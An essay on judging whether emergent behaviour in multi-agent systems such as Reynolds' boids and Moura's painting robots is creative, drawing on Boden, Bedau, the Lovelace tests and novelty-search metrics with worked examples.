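# Judging whether emergent behaviour in multi-agent systems is creative

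## What creativity requires and how behaviour emerges from simple rules

In *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (1987), Craig Reynolds, who worked in the graphics division of the computer company Symbolics, described a program that simulates a flock of birds, which he called "boids". Each boid steers by a few short rules about its neighbours, and the flock results from many boids doing so at once. The flock turns together, splits around a column and rejoins on the far side, although Reynolds did not script the boids' paths.

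Programs that paint, programs that evolve and programs that learn games by playing one another all raise the question of whether their behaviour is creative. The answer depends partly on what creativity requires, which philosophers and psychologists have studied mostly with human beings in mind. It also depends on how much of the behaviour was already in the rules, which is a question for artificial life, the field that studies life-like processes by building them in computers.

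### Two conditions or three

Most psychologists who define creativity use the standard definition, which requires a creative product to be original and effective. *Creativity* (Benedek, 2026), an encyclopedia entry for cognitive scientists, uses the phrase "novel and effective" and counts a solution as effective if it suits the task or people value it. Originality alone is not enough, because there can be "original nonsense", a phrase of Kant's cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023). A random string of letters, for example, is very probably new, but nobody praises it as creative.

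Benedek treats surprise as part of novelty, describing a novel solution as uncommon, different or surprising. The British philosopher Margaret Boden (1936–2025) made surprise one of three separate criteria. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she defined creativity as a capacity for producing ideas or objects that are "new, surprising, and valuable". The distinction matters for the flock because a run can be new without being very surprising. Every run from a fresh random start traces paths that no earlier run traced, but someone who has watched ten runs has a fair idea of what the eleventh will look like.

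Boden explained the criteria of novelty, surprise and value with everyday cases. For novelty, she imagined a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The idea is new to the girl, although Shakespeare had it centuries before. Her example of the simplest kind of surprise was a 100-to-1 outsider winning the Derby. For value, she used marbles in a bag. Shaking the bag brings marbles together in new ways, just as random mixing does with ideas, but a combination of ideas is worth keeping only if some intelligible link connects them. For example, cartoons of Ken Livingstone, the first elected Mayor of London, as a newt worked because he was known to be fond of newts.

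Creativity need not be a yes-or-no judgement; Boden preferred to ask how creative an idea is, and in which ways. Benedek notes that what counts as novel and effective depends on time, culture and the evaluator's background, so the answer can also vary between evaluators. With a computer system, it helps to distinguish the designer, who wrote the rules, from the observer, who watches and describes what the system does, even when one person is both, as Reynolds was.

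### New to whom

People describe products, processes and persons as creative. For the flock, the product is the motion on the screen, and the process is the program's application of the rules in each frame. It is much less clear what corresponds to the person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most definitions start from the product and count a process or person as creative to the extent that it yields creative products.

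Boden called an idea "P-creative" (for psychological) if it is new to whoever produces it, and "H-creative" if it is new in all of history. Newton and Leibniz were both creative because each worked out the calculus independently, even though only one of them can have been first. Psychological novelty is the more basic notion, because any idea that is new in history is also new to its producer, while the reverse is often false. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, thought a science of creativity should explain psychological novelty.

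Boden allowed that we might refuse to call the girl in the sleeve story creative if her teacher had been steering her towards non-literal ways of speaking and had already mentioned one or more of the key ideas. Similarly, a pattern that a program's designer had already put into the rules is a poor candidate for the system's own creation, however good it looks.

The boids' flocking has limited historical novelty. Real birds have always flocked, and animated flocks had been shown before 1987. Reynolds credits a film from Ohio State University, shown in 1985, in which birds fly out of a minaret and pass between columns. The film used a quite different technique, with force fields around the birds and other objects. The novelty in 1987 was therefore more in the method than in the motion, and it was Reynolds who devised the method, not the boids.

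Boden also sorted creativity into three types by how the new idea comes about. Boden gives these definitions:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump.
- Exploratory creativity searches a conceptual space, meaning the set of possibilities that a style, theory or rule system allows. The result was possible all along, but nobody had been there.
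- Transformational creativity changes one or more of the rules that define the space, so that ideas become possible which were not possible before. Chemists took organic molecules to be open strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene is a ring.

Each type surprises for a different reason. A combination is unlikely, exploration finds something that nobody had noticed a familiar style allowed, and transformation produces an idea that had seemed impossible. Boden admitted that there is no sharp line between exploration and transformation, because any change of rule, however trivial, allows something that the old rules ruled out. Someone has to judge whether the change was superficial or fundamental.

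### How the boids fly

In a multi-agent system, an agent is a unit that senses its surroundings and acts on them by a rule or a learned policy. The system consists of several such agents that act in one environment and affect one another. Philosophers often use "agent" to mean a being with intentions, for which "intentional agent" is the clearer term. A boid is an agent in the first sense but has no intentions, even though the flock may look from outside as if it does.

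A boid does not literally see. The program supplies it with the positions and velocities of the flockmates inside a sphere around it, and gives nearer ones more weight. Reynolds lists three steering rules, in order of decreasing precedence:

1. Collision avoidance: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates.
2. Velocity matching: try to match the speed and heading of nearby flockmates.
3. Flock centring: try to stay close to nearby flockmates, by steering towards the centre of their positions.

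Programmers now usually call these separation, alignment and cohesion, the names that lecture slides from Princeton University match to the originals.

At every step each rule produces a request for acceleration, and the requests may conflict. Reynolds first averaged them. This mostly worked, but two urgent requests in opposite directions would cancel out, and the boid would fly into the wall. So he gave each boid a maximum acceleration and had the program allocate it to the requests in order of priority. Suppose the maximum is 1, and collision avoidance requests 0.7, velocity matching 0.5 and flock centring 0.4. Collision avoidance receives its full 0.7, velocity matching receives the remaining 0.3, and flock centring receives nothing at that step.

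Boids released near one another begin to form a flock. Soon they head the same way at about the same speed, and they turn together. Small flocks and stragglers join up into larger flocks. A flock can also split when it meets an obstacle. A separate routine steers each boid past whichever edge of the obstacle is closest to the point where it would have hit, so boids on the left go left and the others go right. Each boid's nearest neighbours have mostly gone the same way, so matching and centring hold it to them, and the half of the flock on the far side has little or no pull on it. Once past the obstacle, the halves merge again if they come close enough.

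The rules contain no instruction to form a flock of a certain shape, turn in unison or split. This is emergent behaviour, a group-level pattern that is not written into any agent's rules. The philosopher Mark Bedau (1998), in *Philosophical Content and Method of Artificial Life*, stresses how little central direction there is. Nothing in the model has information about the state of the whole flock, and no boid directs the others. The restriction to near neighbours is essential. In an earlier version, Reynolds had every boid steer towards the centre of the entire flock, and widely scattered boids all converged on that point at once, which did not look like flocking.

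However, viewers can easily give the boids too much credit. The program also has a "migratory urge", a target that the animator can move to lead the flock. If a flock enters from the left on cue and then climbs out of the frame, someone scripted that. A flock left alone in empty space settles into a steady state that Reynolds found "rather sterile". The most interesting motion comes from encounters with obstacles, and in these simulations the animator placed the obstacles.

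### Determined by the rules and still unforeseen

Reynolds describes his model as "completely deterministic and repeatable", apart from a randomised starting arrangement that the program can reproduce exactly. This seems hard to reconcile with his remark that one of the charms of the work was not knowing how a simulation would go. He reports "many unexpected, pleasant surprises", as well as unexpected annoyances when a deadline was near.

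The usual way to reconcile them is weak emergence, which *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines for any system made of small parts. The system's microdynamic *D* is the rule that determines the parts' next states from their current ones. Its external conditions are the starting state plus anything that later comes in from outside. A macrostate *P* is a pattern made up entirely of the states of the parts. *P* is weakly emergent if and only if it can be derived from *D* and the external conditions, but only by simulation. For the boids, *D* is the steering rules together with the simple physics of flight, and *P* might be "the flock is in two pieces at frame 400".

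Simulating a closed, deterministic system means applying *D* to the starting state, then to the result, and so on, so the work grows with the number of steps. Weakly emergent patterns have no shortcut like the formula for the position of a ball thrown in a vacuum, which takes no more work to evaluate at ten seconds than at one.

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours were alive, and otherwise it dies. Some patterns can be predicted without running the game. In a two-by-two block, every living cell has three living neighbours and survives, while no dead cell next to the block has more than two, so the block never changes. The R pentomino, a pattern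 of five connected cells, throws off debris in all directions and looks as though it might grow without end, but it settles down after 1103 steps. When Bedau wrote, the only known way to find this out was to run the game.

So a behaviour can be fixed by the rules from the start and still be impossible for the person who wrote them to predict without running the program. In Bedau's view this has nothing to do with human weakness, because even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the objection that a definition based on what can be derived is about our knowledge and not about the world. Bedau also knew of no proof that the fate of the R pentomino can't be predicted by a shortcut, so he relied on empirical support instead.

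The dispute probably matters less for judging creativity than it does in metaphysics. Surprise depends on what an observer had reason to expect, so a designer with no practical way to foresee a result can be surprised by it on either reading. Some researchers test for emergence by checking whether an observer who knows the rules is surprised.

However, a designer can foresee emergent behaviour. Reynolds set out to produce flocking, and he thought flocks in a realistic model must be able to split around obstacles. He was hoping for the split, though no rule specifies it. He was surprised by how particular runs unfolded.

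Emergence is also too common to serve as a mark of creativity. Bedau calls weak emergence "the rule, rather than the exception" and grants that even a knife's ability to slice a loaf may count as emergent relative to the knife's molecules. Most weakly emergent patterns are uninteresting. In *Artificial life illuminates human hyper-creativity*, Bedau (2004) uses the boids only to illustrate emergence and looks for creativity in evolution, which produces new and more complex adaptations.

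### The order of the judgement

A judgement of creativity must first specify whether it concerns a single boid, the flock, the whole program or the designer, because "new" has no definite meaning otherwise. A flock splitting around a column may be new to a child watching the screen, but it was not new to Reynolds, who knew that real flocks do it. It is doubtful whether anything can be new to a boid whose rules use only the present positions and velocities of its neighbours.

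The next step is to judge the behaviour by the three criteria. Is it new compared with what came before? Would it surprise an observer who had seen the earlier behaviour, or who knew the rules? Is it valuable, and to whom? Reynolds reported that many viewers recognised his flocks at once and found them delightful to watch. This is some evidence that the flocks had value, though as a likeness of something familiar.

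It makes sense to ask whether the process matters only after examining novelty, surprise and value. Under the standard definition, as Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) point out in *Creativity Reconsidered*, any agent that makes original and effective things can count as creative, however it makes them. Other philosophers add conditions on the process. The best known is the intentional agency condition, which holds that something can be creative only if it was produced by an agent acting on intentions. Philosophers have reached no consensus on which conditions are right, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but novelty, surprise and value can be examined without settling that argument. Starting with the process would also hide most of what there is to find out. If creativity requires intentions, the boids are ruled out immediately, and a flock circling in empty space is judged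 the same as a system that keeps producing new kinds of behaviour for years.

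## Deciding whose creativity is in question

Unlike a simulated flock, a painting remains after the program stops, and people want to know whose work it is. Since the early 2000s, the Lisbon artist Leonel Moura has used swarms of small robots to paint canvases, and he thinks the robots deserve some credit for the results. His robots follow very few rules, so it is fairly easy to see what each candidate for credit contributed.

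*Notes on a New Kind of Art* (Moura, 2015) describes the version Moura built in 2003. Each robot is an oval platform, 20 by 15 centimetres, with colour sensors and two pens, one "warm" and one "cold". It wanders at random over a flat canvas. Where its sensors find no colour, it generates a random number and makes a mark only if the number exceeds a threshold. Where they find colour, it lowers the pen of the same class and reinforces the existing colour. Nearly all the marks are random at first. As they build up, more of them respond to earlier ones, and patches of colour form. According to *Robot Art* (Moura, 2018), the painting ends when the colour reaches a certain density and the robots stop reacting.

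The robots affect one another through the paint rather than by sending messages, much as ants do through scent trails. The biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé called this kind of indirect influence stigmergy. The position of each patch is emergent because no robot's program specifies it.

### Five candidates for the credit

A single robot has the weakest claim to creativity. Boden (1993), in *Autonomy and Artificiality*, treats autonomy as a matter of degree along three dimensions. A creature is more autonomous if its past experience shapes its responses, if its controlling mechanisms are self-generated, and if it can reflect on or modify them. Each of Moura's robots does badly on all three. It responds to the colour under its sensors and to a random number, following a program that someone loads before each run and that it cannot change.

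The group has a better claim, since the patches come from many reactions to many marks. But the group has to include the canvas, because without the paint the robots would interact little except to avoid collisions. The work may also not need a group at all. *RAP* (Moura, 2006) describes a later painting robot with a grid of nine colour sensors that similarly combines initial randomness with feedback from colour. If one robot reacting to its own marks can produce the same sort of picture, the interaction between robots matters less than it seems to.

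The third candidate is the evolutionary or learning process that shaped the agents, which Moura's robots lack. Moura stresses that he built in no fitness measure and no model of good painting, so they paint no better after a hundred canvases than after one. This candidate matters a great deal in other systems, and Boden calls biological evolution "a hugely creative process". In a computer, though, somebody usually has to decide what counts as fit. When Turing (1950) compared machine training to evolution, he put the experimenter's judgement in the place of natural selection.

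The designer is another candidate for the credit. Moura chose the pens, the threshold and the rule that colour attracts more of the same colour. Anyone who writes that rule can expect patches of colour but cannot predict where they will form. Moura credits the robots, arguing that he only taught them to paint and that nobody attributes a novel to the author's schoolteacher. He adds that the robots gather the essential information themselves.

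The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a novelist brings to the book much that the teacher never supplied, whereas almost everything a robot's sensors pick up on the canvas is paint from robots running the same program. Moura also suggests that some people value these paintings less for their shapes and colours than for challenging the belief that only humans make art. If so, that value comes from Moura's idea rather than from the robots.

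The last candidate is the observer. Moura says that the paintings look like random doodles at first and that the patterns become clear only with careful looking. So viewers contribute by finding the patterns, and whoever chooses which canvases to hang contributes too. But viewers do the same with paintings by people, so this is a reason to give observers some credit for art in general and doesn't count especially against the robots.

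As with the flock, what counts as new also depends on whose creativity we are judging. A canvas unlike anything the swarm has painted before may still be routine for Moura, who has watched many being painted.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

One argument for giving the designer all the creative credit dates back to 1843, when Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She wrote that the engine made no claim to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". On this view, Moura gave the swarm its orders and the robots carried them out.

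Turing considered two versions of the objection. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. He answered that nobody can be sure that their own original work is not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching", or the effect of well-known principles. The second is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not calculated carefully enough what to expect. He thought that people who deny that machines can surprise us wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences.

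Turing went further in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk for BBC radio in 1951. He agreed that a machine can only do what we order, since anything else would be a mechanical fault. But he argued that we need not know what our orders will lead to, any more than a gardener needs to understand germination. If a program did something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had "originated something", rather than that the originality lay entirely with the programmers.

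Boden similarly distinguishes what a program instructs a computer to do from what it enables the computer to do. Her example is AARON, a drawing program by the painter Harold Cohen. Cohen called himself a first-class colourist and AARON a world-class one. AARON used colour schemes that he would not have had the courage to use himself, so he could hardly have dictated them.

Turing anticipated the objection that his surprise was a creative act of his own and reflected no credit on the machine. He answered that finding something surprising takes as much of a creative act whether it comes from "a man, a book, a machine or anything else". That seems right, so the observer's contribution does not count against the robots any more than it would against another source of surprise.

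It is less clear that surprise shows origination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci called Turing's reply "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst. Computers do unintended things because programmers are careless or not clever enough, or because hardware fails, and in their view the computer originates nothing in these cases. But the encyclopedia points out that people originate something nearly every time they talk, by producing new sentences that suit the occasion, and that Bringsjord and his colleagues have not shown that a computer can't do this.

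The critics have a point about the swarm. Moura can't predict how a canvas will turn out, but a person can't predict a hundred coin tosses either, and nobody credits the coin with creativity. His surprise shows that he didn't plan the details, which isn't enough to show that the swarm originated them.

### Could a simulated swarm pass the Lovelace test?

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, proposed a stricter standard than surprise. An artificial agent *A*, designed by a human *H*, passes the Lovelace test if and only if three conditions hold:

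1. *A* produces an output *O*.
2. *O* results from processes that *A* can repeat, and not from a fluke hardware error.
3. *H*, or someone with *H*'s knowledge and resources, cannot explain how *A* produced *O* by appeal to *A*'s architecture, knowledge base and core functions.

Suppose someone simulates Moura's swarm, treats the whole swarm as *A*, and records the starting number of the random number generator. The simulation easily meets the first two conditions. But the designer can replay the run, stop at any stroke, and explain why it is there. For example, a warm stroke might be there because robot 4 was at that spot, its sensors read a warm colour, and the program lowered the warm pen. So the swarm seems to fail.

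One could object that a replay is not an explanation. Ten robots making five decisions a second make 180,000 decisions in an hour's painting, and nobody would understand from reading the log why the large cold patch is in the left corner. If a person must be able to grasp an explanation as a whole, perhaps the swarm meets the third condition, but so does a lot of dull software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection more generally. No human can explain in complete detail how a long program reached its output, but a very schematic explanation (input, processing, output) is available even for people, so they would fail the condition too. The third condition doesn't specify the level of explanation, and the verdict on the swarm depends on the level chosen.

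The problem is worse with physical robots, because wheels slip and pens run dry, and the designer can't reconstruct a run unless someone records these events. The same program might then fail the test in simulation and pass it on real robots, only because the records are poorer. But the quality of the records can't determine whether a swarm is creative.

Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the criticism that nothing could pass the original Lovelace Test, because anyone with the resources to build an agent could also explain its output, given enough time. This would hold even for a system that learns, since the designer could work out what data it must have learned from. Riedl's replacement test doesn't depend on whether the output can be explained. A human evaluator chooses a type of artefact and a set of constraints, for example a story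 in which a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat, and judges whether the agent's product meets them. A referee vetoes demands that would be unrealistic for an average person. Each evaluator adds one constraint at a time until the agent fails, and the agent's score is the mean number of challenges it passes per evaluator.

This test is more usable, but it doesn't settle the question of credit. Moura's swarm doesn't take requests, so it would score close to zero however original its canvases were, while a system that follows requests would score higher.

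### Paul Brown's signature

The designer's share might show in the work itself. Connoisseurs attribute paintings by what Boden (2011), in *Anonymity and Evolutionary Art*, calls a personal signature. She means subtle features of the work, which the artist may not even be aware of, rather than a name in the corner. (Moura's later robot does sign its name in the corner.)

Boden's main case is Paul Brown, an artist who took up computers in the hope of losing his personal signature. He sympathised with modernists who wanted the individual to disappear from art, and he expected that having to define his rules clearly would help him find his signature and remove it. Some forty years later, his earliest pieces visibly resembled his latest, and people who knew his work could still recognise it, although Brown himself could not say what the signature was.

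So he and an interdisciplinary team tried evolving robots to draw lines for him, in the Drawbots project. They hoped this would work because random mutation would settle many details that the artist would otherwise have specified, and because a physical robot is open to accidents that nobody programmed. In the 1970s, for example, a kinetic sculpture by Darrell Viner scratched the floor of the Royal Academy in London, which gave Viner an idea for later works.

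Boden identifies the fitness function, the measure that determines which robots have offspring, as the weak point. If Brown chooses it, his taste may return through the selection, and he can't deliberately exclude preferences that he can't identify. The team could restrict the function to simple features that nearly everyone likes, such as shininess. The drawings might then stop looking like Brown's, but the aesthetic decisions would still be of a kind that humans naturally make, and his hand would be, in Boden's words, that of "a generic human being".

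Her conclusion is lopsided, and I think rightly so.

If Brown's signature survives, it would be "bizarre" to credit the robot, because a signature points to a person. Even if the signature disappears, the robot does not automatically get the credit, since Brown may still have directed the selection. The sculptor William Latham's evolved images show that a designer's style can survive in work that surprises him. Boden reports that Latham could not have imagined the images himself, yet they are recognisably in his style, partly because he allowed only minor mutations.

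### Changing one thing at a time

People often argue about credit for a result without checking what the result depends on. In a simulated swarm, this is easy to check by varying the designer's choices while holding the interactions fixed, and then doing the reverse.

The first step is to pick a feature of the painting and measure it. For patches, one could divide the canvas into small squares and calculate the share of neighbouring painted pairs in which both squares are warm or both are cold. If warm and cold squares are equally common and fall independently, the share will be about 0.5. The figures below are invented, and each stands for the average of thirty runs with different random numbers.

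| | Robots react to colour | Robots ignore colour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original marking threshold | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Higher marking threshold | 0.80 | 0.55 |

Switching off the reactions lowers the share by 0.26 in the first row and 0.25 in the second. Raising the threshold lowers it by only 0.02 or 0.01. In this example, the patches depend on the reactions and hardly at all on where Moura set the threshold. The result would differ for other features, such as the palette, which depends entirely on which pens he fitted.

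Switching off all reactions does not isolate the group's contribution, however, because a robot also reacts to its own marks. A simulation can record which robot made each mark, which allows a third setting where robots react only to their own marks. If the share stays near 0.8 in this setting, the patches don't depend on a group, but a drop to 0.6 would mean that the group is mostly responsible for them.

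Moura, the designer, also wrote the reaction rule. If he had made each robot answer a warm mark with a cold one, the patches would probably have broken up, even though the robots would have interacted just as much. If the robots ignored colour, his choice of reaction rule would make no difference. The patches depend on the rule and the interactions together, so we can't sensibly assign Moura a percentage of the credit, just as we can't say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. The check shows which choices a feature depends on, but it can't settle whether credit also requires an agent with intentions.

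The same approach works for evolved robots like Brown's. Brown and three other artists could each write a fitness function for the same robots, and people who know Brown's work could then try to pick out his from the unlabelled drawings. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time. A much better score would mean that his signature had come through in the fitness function, the one thing he still controlled.

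## Measuring novelty

Calling a behaviour new means comparing it with earlier behaviours. To turn the comparison into a number, someone has to choose the earlier behaviours, the features to compare, a way to calculate the distance between two behaviours, and the distance at which a behaviour counts as new. The same flocking behaviour can count as new or not depending on these choices.

### Choosing the reference set

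A behaviour is novel relative to a reference set of earlier behaviours. Boden's psychological novelty, or newness to the producer, is an awkward standard for a machine that may have no psychology. Bird and Stokes, who worked on the Drawbots project, wanted a notion of novelty that could apply to very simple robots, so in *Fractal Drawings* they extended Boden's notion to behaviour in general. A robot's behaviour has individual-relative novelty if it is new compared with that robot's own history, and population-relative novelty if it is new compared with the robot's population.

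One simulated robot in a population of 100 drove a lap of its arena with its pen down, then on the second lap drew short lines parallel to the line from the first. The short lines were new for that robot, but whether they were new for the population depends on what the other 99 had drawn. Selection spreads successful habits, so many of the others may well have done the same.

An observer usually has only the runs that somebody saved, not the full history of a system or its population, so a third kind of novelty is useful, which is being new to the observer's records. Suppose a flock forms a ring for the first time in its run. Other flocks running the same program formed rings last month, but the observer only started recording yesterday. The ring is new to the flock and the records, but not to the population. An observer whose records include films of fish, which often circle like this, would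 not count the ring as new even if no boid had ever formed one.

The behaviour under test must not be in its own reference set, because its distance from itself is zero. In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), a judge compares two language models' ideas for an image, both written to the same brief, and the reference set consists of all the other models' answers to that brief. A program extracts the patterns that those answers share, and the judge marks whether each candidate repeats, transforms or avoids them. The reference set for emergent behaviour should likewise come from similar situations, so it would be fairest to compare a flock that meets a column with other flocks that met columns.

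### Choosing the behaviour descriptor

The behaviour descriptor is the list of measured features that represents a run. For a flock, two features are enough to start with: alignment and spacing. If each boid's heading is drawn as an arrow of length one, alignment is the length of the arrows' sum divided by the number of boids. It is 1 if all the boids head the same way and close to 0 if their headings cancel out. Spacing is the average distance from a boid to its nearest neighbour, divided by the distance at which boids stop responding to one another. A tight flock on the move might have an alignment of 0.9 and a spacing of 0.2.

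Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested how much the descriptor matters. Their method, novelty search, evolves robot controllers by rewarding them for behaving unlike earlier ones, with no reward for approaching a goal. They tried it in two simulated mazes with misleading dead ends, using each robot's final position as the descriptor. In the harder maze, novelty search found a controller that reached the goal in 39 of 40 attempts. Rewarding closeness to the goal succeeded in only 3 of 40, because robots got stuck in dead ends near it.

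They then changed the descriptor. Recording a robot's position 200 times along its route, which gives 400 numbers instead of two, made no significant difference. Dividing the maze into a four-by-four grid, so that all robots ending in the same square counted as identical, made the search about three times slower, but it still worked. The worst choice was to describe each robot only by its distance from the goal, which cut the successes to 11 of 40. Robots in quite different parts of the maze can be equally far from the goal, and this descriptor gives them the same value. So a descriptor can be crude without doing much harm, provided that the behaviours it groups together are similar.

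Alignment and spacing cannot always distinguish one kind of flock from another. Alignment is low when boids circle in a ring, because their headings cancel out, but it is also low when they fly at random. A measure of rotation, the extent to which the boids circle their common centre in the same direction, would separate the two, but somebody has to think of it first. *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search* proposes that a program learn several descriptors during the search and look for diverse patterns under each, rather than rely on one descriptor throughout.

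### The nearest-neighbour score

Lehman and Stanley score a behaviour *x* by its average distance from the *k* most similar behaviours in the reference set:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ₁) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the nearest stored behaviour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. A high score means that *x* lies in a thinly populated region.

Suppose the records hold three runs, with alignment and spacing of (0.9, 0.2), (0.8, 0.3) and (0.85, 0.25). Two new runs come in, and *k* is 2. Ordinary straight-line distance gives:

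| Stored run | Distance from (0.82, 0.28) | Distance from (0.2, 0.7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.113 | 0.860 |
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.028 | 0.721 |
| (0.85, 0.25) | 0.042 | 0.791 |
| **Average of the two smallest** | **0.035** | **0.756** |

The first run is one more tight flock. The second scores over twenty times as high.

The choice of *k* determines how often something has to happen before it stops being new. Suppose the records also contained a run at (0.22, 0.68). With *k* = 1, the score of the run at (0.2, 0.7) would drop to 0.028, because a very similar run is already on record, but with *k* = 2 it would still be 0.375. A *k* of 1 is therefore suited to testing whether a behaviour is the first of its kind, while a larger *k* measures how rare it is. Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis used 15 neighbours in their version of the maze experiment in *Surprise Search*, so a few earlier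 visits to a spot did not make it ordinary.

They also point out that the choice of distance can bias a search, and a change of units can easily cause this. Measured against the three original runs, an unaligned flock at (0.4, 0.25) scores 0.427 and a loose one at (0.85, 0.6) scores 0.327. Recording spacing on a scale from 0 to 10, while leaving alignment as it was, changes the scores to 0.545 and 3.25. The loose flock is now much the more novel of the two, although neither flock has changed. Lehman and Stanley used squared distance in the maze, which exaggerates large gaps. Here it would make the score of the run at (0.2, 0.7) about 440 times that of the ordinary one instead of 21 times. Scores from different set-ups are therefore not comparable.

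### Where to put the threshold

Novelty search adds a behaviour to its permanent archive only if the behaviour's novelty score exceeds a minimum. Later behaviours must then differ from that one too to count as novel. For judging a flock, a sensible minimum is the variation among ordinary runs. The three stored runs score 0.106, 0.106 and 0.071 when each is compared with the other two. The new run that scored 0.035 is less unusual than any of them, and the run that scored 0.756 is far outside their range. Three stored runs are too few for serious use, but the same procedure works with hundreds.

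A fixed threshold also limits how many behaviours can count as new. Alignment and spacing both lie between 0 and 1, so every run is a point in a square. If a new run must be at least 0.5 away from every stored run, the square has room for at most nine runs, whatever the flock does. *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* reports something similar for simplified versions of novelty search. The score and the archive rule together push the stored points to spread out over the space and pack efficiently, and the process converges. If a system seems to run out of new behaviour, the observer should first check whether the descriptor space has any room left.

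### When the novel run is only scatter

The run at (0.2, 0.7), which looked like a discovery, may be random scatter. Twenty boids with random headings have an average alignment of about 0.2, and with nothing holding them together they will probably be far apart. A bug that disabled the steering rules could produce a run like this.

Also measuring rotation would help to identify the scattered run, but would not lower its score. Suppose the stored runs and the scattered run all have a rotation of 0.1. A ring with the same alignment and spacing as the scattered run, but a rotation of 0.95, would score 1.138, and the scattered run would still score 0.756.

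Lehman and Stanley ran into a version of this problem when they removed two of the maze's outer walls. Robots could then wander into the empty space outside, where they could easily stop somewhere no robot had stopped before. Novelty search solved this maze in only 5 of 100 attempts, and rewarding closeness to the goal did no better, with 2 of 100. The walls had helped novelty search because in a closed maze a robot soon has to navigate well to end up anywhere new.

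Bird and Stokes give the human example of a person who puts their head in the oven and announces "We need milk, butter, and bread". This would be new for that person, and nobody would have made them do it, but hardly anyone would call it creative. One response is to require value as well as novelty. Another is to define novelty in a way that takes account of how a behaviour came about.

### Dorin and Korb's alternative

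Dorin and Korb (2009), in *Improbable Creativity*, take the second course. Their basic unit is the framework, a partly random procedure that generates patterns. Cubism, biological evolution and a random number generator are all frameworks in this sense. They define creativity as introducing and using a framework that makes certain patterns more probable than existing frameworks did. On this definition, an object is creative only in a derivative sense, because of the framework that produced it.

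Suppose that a flock forms a ring in one run in a million under the old steering rules, and in one run in a hundred under new rules. The new rules make rings 10,000 times more probable. In a batch of a thousand runs, the old rules have about a 0.1 per cent chance of producing at least one ring, while the new rules are almost certain to produce one. A ring under the old rules would be a fluke, but its nearest-neighbour score would be just as high as that of a ring under the new rules. The ratio is not enough by itself, because rules that raised the probability from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million would have the same ratio, but rings would still be too rare to see in practice.

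When the rules are hidden, a single ring can be evidence that they have changed. If an observer thinks there is one chance in a thousand that someone has installed the new rules, seeing a ring multiplies the odds by 10,000, from 999 to 1 against to about 10 to 1 in favour. Dorin and Korb similarly argue that a work that is very improbable under the known frameworks is some evidence of an unknown one, though even an expert can be wrong about this.

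The probabilities in Dorin and Korb's definition only make sense relative to some resolution, such as counting every run with a rotation above 0.9 as a ring. If runs were described exactly, the old and new probabilities would both be zero, because no two flocks ever have all their boids in the same positions. Dorin and Korb accept this, but reply that nobody measures with infinite precision. Their definition therefore needs a behaviour descriptor, just as the nearest-neighbour score does. It also needs far more data than that score, because one has to see about three million runs without an event to be reasonably confident that it happens less than once in a million runs.

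Under this definition, a flock that runs on fixed rules is not creative when it splits around a column, however striking that looks, because no new framework appears. The credit goes to Reynolds, who introduced a framework. Agents that evolve or learn are different because their rules change, so one can ask whether the new rules make formerly improbable patterns probable.

Dorin and Korb leave value out of their account of creativity. They argue that a work's value depends on the society that receives it, often long after the creative activity is over, so it cannot be part of what made the activity creative. Critics long undervalued women's contributions to art and science, and it would be perverse to conclude that these women were less creative than their male contemporaries. Dorin and Korb drop appropriateness for a related reason. If a painter breaks the rules of visual art, people may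 doubt whether the result is visual art, but that is no reason to doubt its creativity. Anyone who cares about value can still speak of "valued creativity", and separating the two allows work to be called creative even if people dislike it.

One objection to defining creativity by novelty without value is that random programs such as Racter would count as highly creative. Racter filled sentence templates with randomly selected words, producing lines like "I am a computer, not some lamb or chicken or beef". Readers found it original at first but soon got bored. Dorin and Korb answer that randomness usually adds a very narrow kind of novelty, which a program quickly exhausts. Mozart's dice game for composing waltzes reliably gave pretty results because Mozart had constrained the outcomes so tightly, which left little room for creative variation. Dorin and Korb think such cases illustrate their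 definition rather than refute it.

The reply works if we describe the output coarsely enough. Each of Racter's sentences was improbable, but its templates had always produced sentences of that general kind. Likewise, scattered boids never repeat their exact positions, but an alignment of about 0.2 is expected from random motion, which is a very old framework. So the run that scored 0.756 would not count as creative under Dorin and Korb's definition.

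That verdict depends on including random motion among the existing frameworks. If the list contained only the flocking rules, a designer who switched off the steering would make scatter probable for the first time and would count as creative. The judgement therefore still depends on the choice of reference set, which now contains procedures instead of behaviours. Dorin and Korb advise stating the list explicitly.

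### Using foundation models to compare simulated worlds

A hand-picked descriptor misses novelty in any aspect of a flock's behaviour that nobody thought to measure. Since 2024, researchers have tried to solve this problem with foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on very broad data. One of them, CLIP, was trained on images and their captions from the internet. It converts an image into a long list of numbers, and images with similar content tend to get similar lists. That list can serve as the behaviour descriptor.

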